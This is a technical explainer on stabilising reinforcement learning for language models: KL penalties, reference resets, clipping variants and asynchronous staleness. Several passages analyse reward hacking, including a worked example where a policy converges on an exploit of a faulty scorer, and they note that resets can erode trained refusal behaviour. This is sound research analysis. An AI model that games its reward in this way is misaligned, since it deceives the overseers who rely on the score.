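|---|---|
| k1 is in the loss | Changing β has no consistent effect on drift from the reference |
| k3 is in the reward | Accuracy collapses, even with different values of β |
| The penalty has the wrong sign | KL divergence grows faster when β is larger |
| The reference is the wrong checkpoint | KL divergence is clearly above zero before the first update |
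| The tokens come from a different policy | k1 may average below zero over many samples, while k3 looks normal |
| The trainable weights are frozen | KL divergence stays at zero and the reward does not improve |
| The number format is too coarse | Probability ratios reach extreme values in the first few steps |

k3 can hide a mix-up between models because it is never negative. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result is still a non-negative measure of difference when the tokens come from another source, but it no longer estimates KL divergence in either direction. Plotting k1 alongside k3 makes this error easier to notice.

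Haque and colleagues encountered the last two errors in the table when they trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters with PPO. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Some versions of the software also froze the added matrices, so training still generated responses and calculated a loss but never changed the policy. Merging the old matrices into the model and attaching new ones fixed this.

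Their other error came from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. For log-probabilities between −4 and −8, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart, so subtracting two similar ones can lose most of the real difference. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, the researchers saw probability ratios above a million during the first steps, and switched the PPO calculations to 32-bit numbers.

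Tang and Munos's simplest experiment can also test new code. It starts with a policy that differs from the reference and trains it on the penalty alone. If the KL divergence doesn't fall, the penalty is not working.

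## Keeping the reference fixed, updating it or dropping it

Even when the penalty is coded correctly, the trainer still has to choose which model it should pull the policy towards. Some published recipes keep one frozen reference model for the whole run, some replace it at intervals with a copy of the current policy, and others leave the penalty out.

Only a fixed reference limits the total distance between the finished model and the original, but it also limits improvement. If the best policy is far from the reference, a strong penalty keeps the run from reaching it, while a weak one may not restrain the run when it goes wrong.

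### The case for dropping the penalty

The case for dropping the reference is strongest with verifiable rewards. Unlike a reward model, a program that compares the final answer with a known one applies the same test however unusual the reasoning becomes, so the penalty is no longer needed to keep responses close to those the scorer can judge reliably. Dropping the penalty also avoids running every response through the reference model.

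DAPO, an open recipe from 2025, is a well-known example of dropping the penalty. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a refinement of GRPO that removes the penalty but adds other safeguards. It averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, uses separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in probability, and discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. Open-Reasoner-Zero and OLMo 3 also omit the penalty. Because these recipes still clip their updates, their success does not show that an unrestrained policy gradient is stable.

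Training can still fail in other ways when the checker is reliable. When Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, the training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked at about step 140 and then fell. They call this over-optimisation, but by Lambert's distinction it is closer to overfitting, because the same kind of check graded the training problems and AIME24, and the model got worse only on AIME24.

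The model's output can also become incoherent. Ma and colleagues calculated the reward by compiling the code and running unit tests in the programming runs that collapsed without a constraint.

### Why RL may stay close without a penalty

Runs without a KL penalty may succeed partly because RL tends not to move a model far from its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can in simulation. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some by imitation and some with GRPO. The GRPO runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. As the RL models improved at the new task, their earlier skills hardly changed. The imitation-trained models reached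 similar scores on the new task only by losing much of their earlier skills, and the loss was sharpest in mathematics.

To study the cause, the researchers built a much smaller problem in which a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different policies can therefore achieve perfect accuracy. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on that task.

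The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites for the link between KL divergence and forgetting comes from this small network. For the language models it was 0.71. Both figures use forward KL, with the original model first. In the small network, reverse KL, the order used in RLHF penalties, gave an R² of 0.93, while measures of weight change gave at most 0.58.

Two further tests suggest that distance from the original network affects forgetting more than the choice of algorithm does. In the first, the researchers calculated which fully correct set of labels was closest to the original network's answers. Imitation training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In the second, imitation training on the output of an RL-trained model gave about the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL.

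Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that RL forgets less, but they attributed this to learning from wrong answers, which ordinary imitation training lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the chemistry task with four methods. An RL method that learned only from correct responses behaved like GRPO, and a method that used wrong responses from another model behaved like imitation. These results favour Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation that sampling from the current policy keeps that policy close to its starting point.

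They also prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under certain conditions, a policy gradient converges on the policy closest to the starting one among those that always succeed. This is Dymetman's filtered model, if the policy can represent it. The proof treats training as repeatedly filtering out wrong answers and refitting the policy to the rest, but plain gradient steps can take a different path.

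Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and a wrong one 0.2. The filtered model keeps the three-to-one ratio between the correct answers. If each answer has its own logit, small exact gradient steps raise each correct answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability, so the ratio grows. At 99% accuracy, it is about ten to one. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point is then 0.27 nats, compared with 0.18 for the closest policy with the same accuracy. The policy is still near its starting point, but it has lost more variety than the task required.

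If the reward is wrong, the policy closest to the reference among those that earn full reward can still be a bad one. In the three-answer example, only the exploit scores 1.0, so the closest policy with full reward gives the exploit every time and is 6.9 nats from the reference.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier models or training on samples from older policies. PPO usually takes several steps on each batch, so the later steps use samples from a slightly older policy, and in Ma and colleagues' unconstrained PPO runs the KL divergence eventually spiked. The tendency to stay close to the starting model therefore does not limit how far a run can move from it.

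### Moving the reference during a run

Resetting the reference lets the penalty restrain each stage of training without holding the policy near its starting point throughout. *DeepSeekMath* described resetting the reference when retraining the reward model. This timing makes sense because the new reward model has been trained on the current policy's text, so the range of text it scores reliably has moved with the policy.

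More recent recipes for training reasoning models reset the reference to help optimisation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged training. ProRL's developers found that the penalty towards a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates, so they replaced the reference periodically. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was also trained with periodic resets and a very small β of 0.001. EMA Policy Gradient uses a running average of the policy's weights as the reference, so the reference changes gradually.

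Some objectives contain a moving reference without an explicit penalty. The developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 trained the policy to satisfy

β ln(π(y)/πt(y)) ≈ r(y) − r̄

where πt is the policy at the start of the current round and r̄ is its average reward on the prompt. With β = 2, a response that scores 0.5 above average should become e^0.25, or 1.28, times as probable. A larger β asks for a smaller change. The absence of a KL term in a recipe therefore does not always mean the absence of an anchor.

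### How the best answer can disappear while reward rises

Huang, Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resets, based on coverage. For a single prompt, they take the probability that the policy produces one of the highest-scoring responses and divide 1 by it. The result is the average number of samples needed to find such a response. Averaging over prompts gives

C(π) = E[1 / π(best responses | prompt)]

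A lower C means better coverage. Because C is an average over prompts, one difficult prompt can dominate it. If a policy finds a best response half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, the reciprocals of those probabilities are 2 and 100, and C is 51.

Ordinary policy-gradient training starts with the original model's coverage but can lose it. The researchers prove this with an example that uses a single prompt. The best answer starts with probability 1/6 and has reward 1. A slightly worse answer starts with probability 1/3 and has reward 1 − 3ε, where ε is the shortfall in average reward that the trainer will accept. About 1/ε worthless answers share the remaining probability of 1/2. C starts at 6, so 26 samples from the original model would include the best answer 99% of the time.

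With ε = 0.01, the second answer has a reward of 0.97 and the average reward is 0.49. Each answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 1/6 × 0.51 = 0.085 for the best answer and 1/3 × 0.48 = 0.16 for the second. The second answer's logit rises almost twice as fast because the policy already gives that answer more often, and its lead over the best answer then grows.

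Each worthless answer is so rare that its logit hardly changes, and it loses probability mainly because the second answer gains it. The best answer gains a little probability at first, then also loses it to the second answer. Average reward rises throughout this phase because a nearly perfect answer is replacing worthless ones. By the time the worthless answers have almost gone, the best answer is rare too, so the gradient that should restore it is tiny and the reward curve shows a long plateau.

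The proof uses exact gradients, so it involves no sampling noise. If responses were sampled, an answer whose probability had fallen to 1 in 6,000 would appear in only about 1% of groups of 64 responses.

### Why a weak penalty acts too late

A KL penalty towards the original model should counteract the decline in the best answer's probability. But for the final policy to come within ε of the maximum reward in this example, the penalty coefficient β can be at most 3ε/ln 4. With a larger β, even the optimal policy under the penalty is too close to the original model to come within ε.

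| Accepted shortfall ε | Largest usable β | Coverage number C that the theorem guarantees the run will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 1.7 (below the starting value of 6) |
| 0.001 | 0.0022 | About 390 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00022 | About 10 billion |

Suppose the penalty coefficient β is 0.02 and the best answer has become a thousand times rarer than under the original model. The penalty then adds 0.02 × ln 1000, or 0.14, to the answer's reward. The update multiplies this bonus by the answer's probability, which is now 1/6,000. Because the bonus grows only logarithmically as the probability falls, the policy has almost stopped giving the answer by the time the bonus is large enough to matter.

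The table also shows that the theorem does not guarantee any loss of coverage at a shortfall of 1%. The exponential effect appears when a trainer demands near-perfect reward and a common answer is almost as good as the best one.

### How resets with a strong penalty avoid the collapse

The researchers' remedy is to solve a series of easy problems. Each round takes the current policy as the reference and applies a strong penalty, with β of about the same size as the rewards. The target for the round is the optimum of the penalised objective, with the current policy in place of the original model. If every round reaches its target exactly, the policy after t rounds is

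πt(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(t·r(y)/β)

The exponential factor depends on a response's reward, not on how common it is. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the best answer against a worthless one by 2.7, and against the second answer by 1.03. A strong penalty keeps each round's target close to the current policy, so gradient steps can reach it before the advantage of common answers distorts the result.

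In practice, each round reaches its target only approximately. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the error in every round is small enough, the shortfall after T rounds is at most β ln(2C)/T, where C is the original model's coverage number. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the original model.

They illustrate the difference with a small simulation in which the best answer scores 1, a more common one scores 0.8 and a hundred others score 0. With exact gradients and a fixed reference, plain policy-gradient training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520.

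### What the theorem leaves open

The collapse theorem shows that such a failure can happen but does not establish how often it does. Its example has one prompt and a separate logit for every answer. The researchers expect the effect to persist in more complex training, but the simulation is their only experiment.

The full guarantees for resets, which cover both samples and gradient steps, assume that the policy adjusts one set of weights on fixed features from the original model and that the reward is a linear function of those features. A real network's features change during training. The theory also treats a whole response as a single choice, so it leaves out how length and individual tokens affect the updates, and it does not apply to agents that act over many turns.

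The condition on each round is also very strict. With C = 6, β = 1 and an accepted shortfall of 0.01, the bound requires 249 rounds, each ending within about 6 billionths of a nat of its target. The coverage guarantee then holds for at least 80% of prompts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so looser training may also work. However, common recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch and are not designed to solve each round this accurately. The researchers also leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage, which matters for recipes such as DAPO.

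In this theory, "best" means highest-scoring. The highest-scoring response in the three-answer example is the exploit, so a method that preserves coverage also preserves the policy's ability to find the exploit.

### When a better reference was not enough

*ARMOR* tested whether a KL penalty could prevent a real run from declining after its peak. Huang, Wu and colleagues took the Qwen2.5-Math-7B checkpoint from just before its AIME24 score declined, made it the reference, and continued training with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while 1.0 kept the model stable but stopped it from improving. The pattern was the same with k2 and k3 in the loss. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

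The researchers attribute the problem to reverse KL, which does little to penalise the policy for abandoning solutions. As they raised β, reverse KL fell sharply but forward KL fell much more slowly, as one would expect if the policy kept only some of the reference's methods.

These results neither confirm nor refute the coverage theory. The stall at β = 1.0 resembles a single round with no round after it, and the experiment did not combine that strong penalty with resets. The failures also differ, since training reward plateaus in coverage collapse but kept rising here.

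*ARMOR* replaces the penalty with correct responses from the reference model. Each group of responses includes one of these, called an anchor sample, and the rest come from the current policy. The policy therefore keeps learning from solutions it might otherwise stop producing. The researchers exclude the reference model's wrong answers because training against them pushed the policy away from the reference and made the run less stable.

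They also calculate importance ratios as if both the old and the current policy were mixed with the reference. This widens the clipping range for tokens that are likely under the reference. Suppose the mixture is 80% policy and 20% reference, and the ordinary limit lets a token's probability rise by 20%. If a token has a probability of 0.10 under the old policy, the ordinary limit is 0.12. If the same token has a probability of 0.40 under the reference, mixing raises the limit to 0.14.

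Training with anchor samples alone was stable but levelled off lower. The mixed ratio alone raised the peak AIME24 score from 37% to above 40%, but performance still declined later.

| Starting checkpoint | Further steps | Average mathematics score | Score when any of 16 attempts may be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 200 | 40.6 → 45.8 | 60.5 → 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 240 | 43.1 → 44.8 | 56.8 → 56.8 |
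| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 220 | 45.6 → 54.3 | 70.6 → 72.2 |

QAE is a variant that uses a different baseline for advantages. The last column is a rough measure of coverage on these tests. Coverage rose less than average accuracy, so most of the gain came from the model more reliably producing answers it could already find. Scores on two general benchmarks rose in both DAPO runs and fell by one to two points in the QAE run. The researchers chose all these checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which inflates the results on that test but not on the others.

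Here too, runs that replaced the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps reached higher accuracy than a run that never replaced it, although that run still beat the DAPO baseline. The method also recovered a model that had declined for 60 steps, but it reached a higher score when it started from the peak. A reset copies the policy's faults as well as its skills, so it is safer to reset to a checkpoint that has passed a held-out test than to the current policy at a scheduled step.

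### A reference model that edits the policy's answers

Ma and colleagues keep the original model but use it to correct responses instead of comparing probabilities. They give it the prompt and the policy's response and ask for a minimally corrected version, which the policy then learns to imitate. The original model should copy a sound response word for word, so the constraint almost disappears. When a response has begun to degenerate, the correction pulls the policy back towards coherent text near what it was already writing.

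In their PPO runs, this constraint prevented the collapse while both the reward and the KL divergence from the original model continued to rise. They then added the constraint to DAPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, which improved results on four Python benchmarks by an average of 30.8% in relative terms over DAPO alone. DAPO normally has no KL penalty, so this comparison shows the benefit of adding the editor rather than of replacing a penalty with it.

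As the policy improves, the original model's edits more often make the policy's answers worse, so the researchers keep only edits that earn a higher reward than the response they correct. With a faulty scorer, this filter would also discard an edit that removed an exploit, because removing it would lower the score. The method is therefore better at keeping responses coherent than at preventing the policy from exploiting a faulty scorer.

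### What a moving reference gives up

The formula for repeated rounds shows that resets weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model. After t rounds with coefficient β, the target is the same as that of a single run against the original model with coefficient β/t. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.2 lead to the same policy as one fully optimised run at β = 0.02. Resets make this policy easier to reach, but it is no safer than if a single run had produced it.

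The three-answer example makes the problem visible. The table assumes β = 0.2 and that every round reaches its target.

| Rounds completed | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) | Exploit's share | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.9% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 4.9% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.17 | 16% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 3.17 | 35% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 6.86 | 99.6% | under 0.01 |

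No round moves the policy more than 0.30 nats, and the movement per round shrinks as the exploit takes over. A trainer who plotted only the KL divergence from the latest reference would see it shrink as the run failed. To plot the divergence from the original model as well, the trainer would need to keep one more frozen copy and run it on a sample of responses.

With a reliable checker and a narrow task, a large total distance from the original model may be acceptable or even necessary. It is harder to accept when the original model was trained to refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty, and the trainer relied on the penalty to preserve those habits. After the first reset, the penalty preserves whatever behaviour the policy has by then, including any deterioration. Dropping the penalty removes even that protection. The tests in *RL's Razor* mostly measure knowledge and skill, so they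 do not settle whether a large distance is acceptable in such cases.

A fixed reference does not fully safeguard conduct either, as Ziegler and colleagues' explicit but fluent model showed. Once developers update the reference, they need separate rewards, examples and tests for conduct. DeepSeek's developers addressed conduct more directly after R1-Zero, a predecessor of R1, reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that they first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then included language consistency in the RL training. They later added training on non-reasoning tasks and a second RL stage for helpfulness and harmlessness.

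## Limiting how far each update moves the model

A KL penalty against a reference model helps limit how far the policy drifts over a whole run, but one bad update can ruin the policy before the penalty has much effect. Trainers therefore limit each update too, usually with PPO's clipping or a variant of it.

### How small changes per token add up

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an update raises the log-probability of every token in a 1,000-token response by 0.01, the response's log-probability rises by 10, and its probability grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Lowering each token's log-probability by 0.01 instead makes the response about 22,000 times less probable. A trainer who looked at the tokens one by one would see nothing unusual in either case, because each token's probability changes by only about 1%.

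The changes have this effect only if they go in the same direction. If each token's log-probability moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the total would typically be about 0.01 × √1,000 = 0.32, a factor of only 1.4 in the answer's probability. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the update pushes them all in the same direction and their changes are likely to add up.

### Why the samples must come from a nearby policy

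Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers often split a large batch into several mini-batches and take a gradient step on each. After the first step, the current policy differs from the one that generated the rollouts. Trainers usually correct for this by weighting each response by its importance ratio. If the current policy is twice as likely to produce a response as the policy that sampled it, the response gets a weight of two.

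For a whole response, this ratio is a product of up to thousands of token ratios, and it varies so much from one response to the next that the gradient estimate becomes mostly noise. PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by its own ratio. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, work out when this shortcut is justified. They write each token's ratio as 1 + δ. If every δ is small, the ratio for the response is

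(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

The right-hand side leaves out all products of two or more δs. Under this approximation, the token-level update has the same gradient as the expected reward of whole responses, which is the objective the trainer cares about. The table shows how accurate the approximation is when every token has a ratio of 1.01.

| Tokens in the response | Exact ratio | Approximation |
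|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | About 21,000 | 11 |

The update formula is therefore reliable only near the policy that produced the samples, and longer responses require the two policies to be closer.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues split the gap between the two policies into two factors:

token ratio = (old policy in the training software / old policy in the sampling software) × (current policy / old policy, both in the training software)

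The left-hand factor is the training-inference mismatch, which arises because the sampling and training software can give the same text different probabilities even with identical weights. The right-hand factor comes from staleness, meaning the updates made since the policy generated the rollout, and it is the only factor that clipping can limit. If the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.50, the training software gives it 0.48, and later updates raise that to 0.54, the factors are 0.96 and 1.125, and their product, the token's ratio, is 1.08.

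The Qwen researchers tested this account on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Each gradient step used 1,024 responses. With one step per batch, there was no staleness, and a plain policy gradient with a correction for the software mismatch was the most stable method they tried. With two or four steps per batch, runs without clipping collapsed early, as did runs without a separate safeguard for the choice of subnetworks. The runs that stayed stable reached about the same peak performance whether or not they reused samples.

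### PPO's clipped objective

For each token, PPO maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where r is the token's importance ratio and A its advantage. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The table gives the value of the objective and the effect on the token's probability.

| Ratio r | Advantage of +1 | Advantage of −1 |
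|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7; the update raises it | −0.8; no gradient |
| 1.0 | 1.0; the update raises it | −1.0; the update lowers it |
| 1.3 | 1.2; no gradient | −1.3; the update lowers it |
| 5.0 | 1.2; no gradient | −5.0; the update lowers it, with five times the usual weight |

A token from a good response stops contributing to the gradient once it has become more than 20% more probable, and a token from a bad response stops once it has become more than 20% less probable. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, its gradient stays active and can correct the error, because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. This minimum never exceeds the unclipped objective, so Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound.

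### What clipping does not bound

Once a token's probability has moved past the limit, clipping removes that token's own gradient but doesn't move the probability back. Because all tokens share the model's weights, the gradients of other tokens can push the probability further in the same direction.

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because the current and old policies are still identical and every ratio is 1. The size of that step depends on the learning rate, any cap on the overall gradient, and the optimiser's settings. The company MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that the default settings of AdamW, a common optimiser, could prevent its training from converging. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant, usually 10^−8. Most of the gradients in MiniMax's run were below 10^−14, so the usual constant would have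 been far larger than they were. MiniMax reduced it to 10^−15.

Limiting the change in each token's probability also does little to limit the change in the probability of the whole response. A thousand tokens can each become 20% more probable without exceeding the range, which makes the response about 10^79 times as probable. The limit also resets with every batch, because the current policy replaces the old one as the reference. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends up about six times as probable.

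Another gap, shown in the last row of the table, is that the weight on a token has no upper limit when the advantage is negative. Such a token can become much more probable after sampling because it also appears in good responses, and it can then dominate the update for its batch.

### A higher limit for rare tokens

Clipping restrains rare tokens most, because the change it allows is proportional to a token's probability. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. For a token at 0.90, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. One batch can therefore raise a likely token's probability to nearly 1, but a rare token needs many batches to become likely.

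*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, traces a rapid fall in entropy partly to this asymmetry. In their first runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the responses within some groups became almost identical, and the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The researchers raised the upper limit to 1.28 but left the lower one at 0.8, because lowering it would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero.

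The rare token can now reach 0.0128 in one batch. The increases compound, so at the fastest rate the limits allow, going from 0.01 to 0.50 takes 22 batches with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

The change kept entropy higher and made the samples more varied, but it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only slightly, from 36 to 38. All of DAPO's changes together raised the score from 30 to 50, and the largest single gain, of eight points, came from discarding prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. The researchers added the changes one after another, so the gain measured for each depends partly on the order. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes a prolonged training run, also found that the higher limit helped to retain entropy.

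### Clipping whole responses

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), also at Qwen, object to using token ratios at all in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. Importance weighting works by averaging over many samples from the same distribution, but GRPO has only one sample from each next-token distribution, the token the policy wrote. They argue that the ratios therefore add noise that builds up over long responses. They had seen GRPO runs collapse, and often could not reverse the collapse even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping range.

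Their algorithm, GSPO, calculates one ratio for each response:

s = (probability under the current policy / probability under the old policy)^(1/length)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If s leaves the permitted range in the direction that the advantage favours, GSPO drops the whole response from the update. The range is narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the published experiments. In the 1,000-token example, s is 1.01, so GSPO would discard the response, although none of its tokens comes close to GRPO's limit. Unlike token clipping, GSPO bounds the change in a whole response's probability, but the bound loosens as responses get longer. The upper limit lets the probability grow by a factor of about 1.5 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 55 for one of 10,000 tokens.

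Zheng, Liu and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, taking four gradient steps per batch. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but the model trained with it learned faster and did better on mathematics and programming tests for the same amount of computation. GSPO also didn't need the extra safeguard for the model's subnetworks that GRPO required. The Qwen team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

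It is less clear why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same type of model using GSPO's clipping, with and without the response-level weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit seems to come from the clipping. The Qwen team had called GRPO's objective ill-posed, but five months later it defended token-level weights as a valid approximation when the policies are close, and went back to clipping individual tokens. GSPO also has drawbacks. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that a single ratio for the whole response hides differences between its tokens, and that such tight limits can slow learning.

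### Capping the weight and keeping the gradient

MiniMax found a different fault in token clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, and MiniMax's base model rarely wrote them. When one appeared in a successful response, the first update raised its probability past the limit. MiniMax took 16 gradient steps per batch, so clipping excluded the word from the later steps. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

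MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, keeps every token's gradient but caps the importance ratio that multiplies it. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens might have a positive advantage, with 999 tokens now 1% more probable than when it was sampled and one rare word twice as probable.

| Algorithm | The 999 ordinary tokens | The rare word |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO or DAPO | Full gradient | No gradient |
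| GSPO | No gradient | No gradient |
| CISPO | Full gradient | Gradient with a capped weight |

In MiniMax's test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO reached DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. The company still used CISPO a year later, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

Capping the weight is a looser restraint than cutting off the gradient, because a token's probability can keep moving in the same direction until training on the batch ends. Zheng, Lin and colleagues criticise CISPO for this reason, but their evidence is indirect. The unclipped runs that collapsed capped token weights loosely, at 5, and the researchers deliberately chose number formats that made the software mismatch large. No test has compared CISPO at its recommended settings with token clipping under those conditions.

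### Staleness in asynchronous training

In synchronous training, the trainer waits until the policy has finished every rollout in a batch, so a few very long responses can leave most of the processors idle. In asynchronous training, some processors keep generating rollouts while others update the weights. Earlier asynchronous systems ran up to three times as fast, but their rollouts came from a policy several updates old. If the software loads new weights in the middle of a response, different parts of that response may come from different versions of the model.

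In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Nvidia studied how such runs fail. They let the policy that generates a rollout lag at most k updates behind the policy that learns from it. They weighted each response by the full product of its token ratios, which is theoretically correct but can let a few responses outweigh all the others.

The effective sample size measures this concentration:

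ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each response. If 64 responses all have a weight of 1, the ESS is 64. If one has a weight of 8 and the other 63 have weights of 0.1, the ESS is 14.3²/64.6, or about 3. The trainer has paid for 64 responses, but the gradient is about as noisy as one based on three.

### Collapse at a lag of 12

In the hardest comparison, Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with batches of 64 and a lag of up to 12 updates. A synchronous run trained smoothly, but most of the asynchronous runs collapsed, whether the researchers capped large weights or discarded the responses that had them. One strict rule discarded every response, leaving nothing to learn from. GSPO did not reliably prevent collapse either, and switching to a more precise number format only delayed it.

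The researchers ran this test on older processors known to increase the software mismatch, so staleness was not the only problem in these runs. Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model on newer processors give clearer evidence of the effect of staleness. With a lag of 10 on competition-style mathematics, the ESS fell first. The KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one then rose sharply, and reward and test accuracy dropped abruptly.

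Their remedy, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), keeps a cap of 8 on the weights and adds two changes. It reduces the learning rate when the ESS falls:

learning rate = normal rate × √(ESS share now / ESS share with fresh samples)

The ESS share is the ESS divided by the batch size, or about 0.05 in the example of 64 responses. If the share with fresh samples is 1, the learning rate drops to 22% of its normal value for that update. VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from the rewards. GRPO uses the plain average of the group's rewards, while VCPO uses an average in which a response counts for more if it has a large importance weight and a large gradient. These responses add the most noise, and a baseline close to their rewards reduces that noise. The calculation made each step 19% slower in the researchers' implementation.

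Training with VCPO stayed stable on GSM8K at a lag of 12, and training of a 7-billion-parameter model stayed stable at a lag of 128. The table compares VCPO with synchronous training of that model.

| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | Processor hours, synchronous | Processor hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
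| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Permanently cutting the learning rate to a tenth was a poor substitute. It reduced the risk of collapse, but it also shrank sound updates, which slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy.

### A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a KL penalty on the GSM8K task at a lag of 12. They capped the response weights at 8 and set β = 0.001. They subtracted the penalty from the reward, as Shah and colleagues had recommended. The run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty.

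The penalty was very weak. At β = 0.001, a response that has become 22,000 times more probable than under the reference model loses only 0.01 points of reward, while a correct answer receives 1. A stronger penalty might have delayed the collapse, perhaps with a greater loss of accuracy. The experiment covered only one value of β and one small model.

The penalty is also unlikely to help much because it measures how far the current policy is from the reference model, whereas the noise in these runs came from the gap between the current policy and the one that generated the rollouts. When the penalty is part of the reward, the same importance weights scale it as scale the rest of the reward, so if three responses dominate the batch, they dominate the penalty's gradient too.

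### Why entropy falls

Even when every update is small, a run can gradually lose the variety that RL needs to find better answers. Researchers call a rapid loss of this variety entropy collapse. In the two-answer example, where the policy starts with equal probabilities and the reward favours A, three exact updates reduce the entropy from 0.69 nats to 0.66, 0.59 and 0.50. Some loss is unavoidable, since learning to prefer A means choosing B less often.

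Cui and colleagues gave a general formula in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). As *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) states it, a small step changes the entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

where p is a token's probability and Δz the change in its logit. The covariance is positive when the update mostly raises tokens that are already likely, and entropy then falls. It is negative when the update mostly raises unlikely ones. Competent models are usually right when they are confident, so the first case is the normal one. According to *ENVS* (2026), Cui and colleagues found a positive covariance throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two other algorithms. The effect feeds on itself, because each batch comes from a policy that the last update has already narrowed.

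Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give a rule for single tokens. If an update raises one token's logit by a small amount ε, the entropy changes by about

ΔH ≈ −ε · p · (H + ln p)

Rewarding a token therefore lowers the entropy H if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises H if the probability is below that threshold. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 nats and the threshold is 0.45. Raising the logit of the most likely token by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.03 nats, while raising the logit of either other token by the same amount increases the entropy by about 0.015 nats.

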